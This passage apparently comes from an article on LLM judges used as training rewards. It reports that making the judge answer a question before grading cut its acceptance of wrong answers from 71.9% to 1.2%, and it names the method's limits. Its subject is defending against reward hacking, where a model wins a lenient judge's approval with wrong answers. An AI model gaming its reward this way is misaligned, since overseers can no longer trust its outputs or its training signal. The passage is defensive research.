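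The largest improvement came from having the judge answer the question itself before using the answer under review. In Zhou's experiments, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A prompt that only told the judge to recompute the answer left the share at 71.9%, and larger judges didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou used the verdict from the answer-first method as the training reward, the judge continued to reject the wrong answers.

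This defence depends on the judge's own answers being right. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) raises this objection in its title. In Zhou's analysis, if the judge really works independently, its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The defence also requires a question whose answer the judge can work out, which excludes matters of preference such as what `average_order` should return for a new customer.
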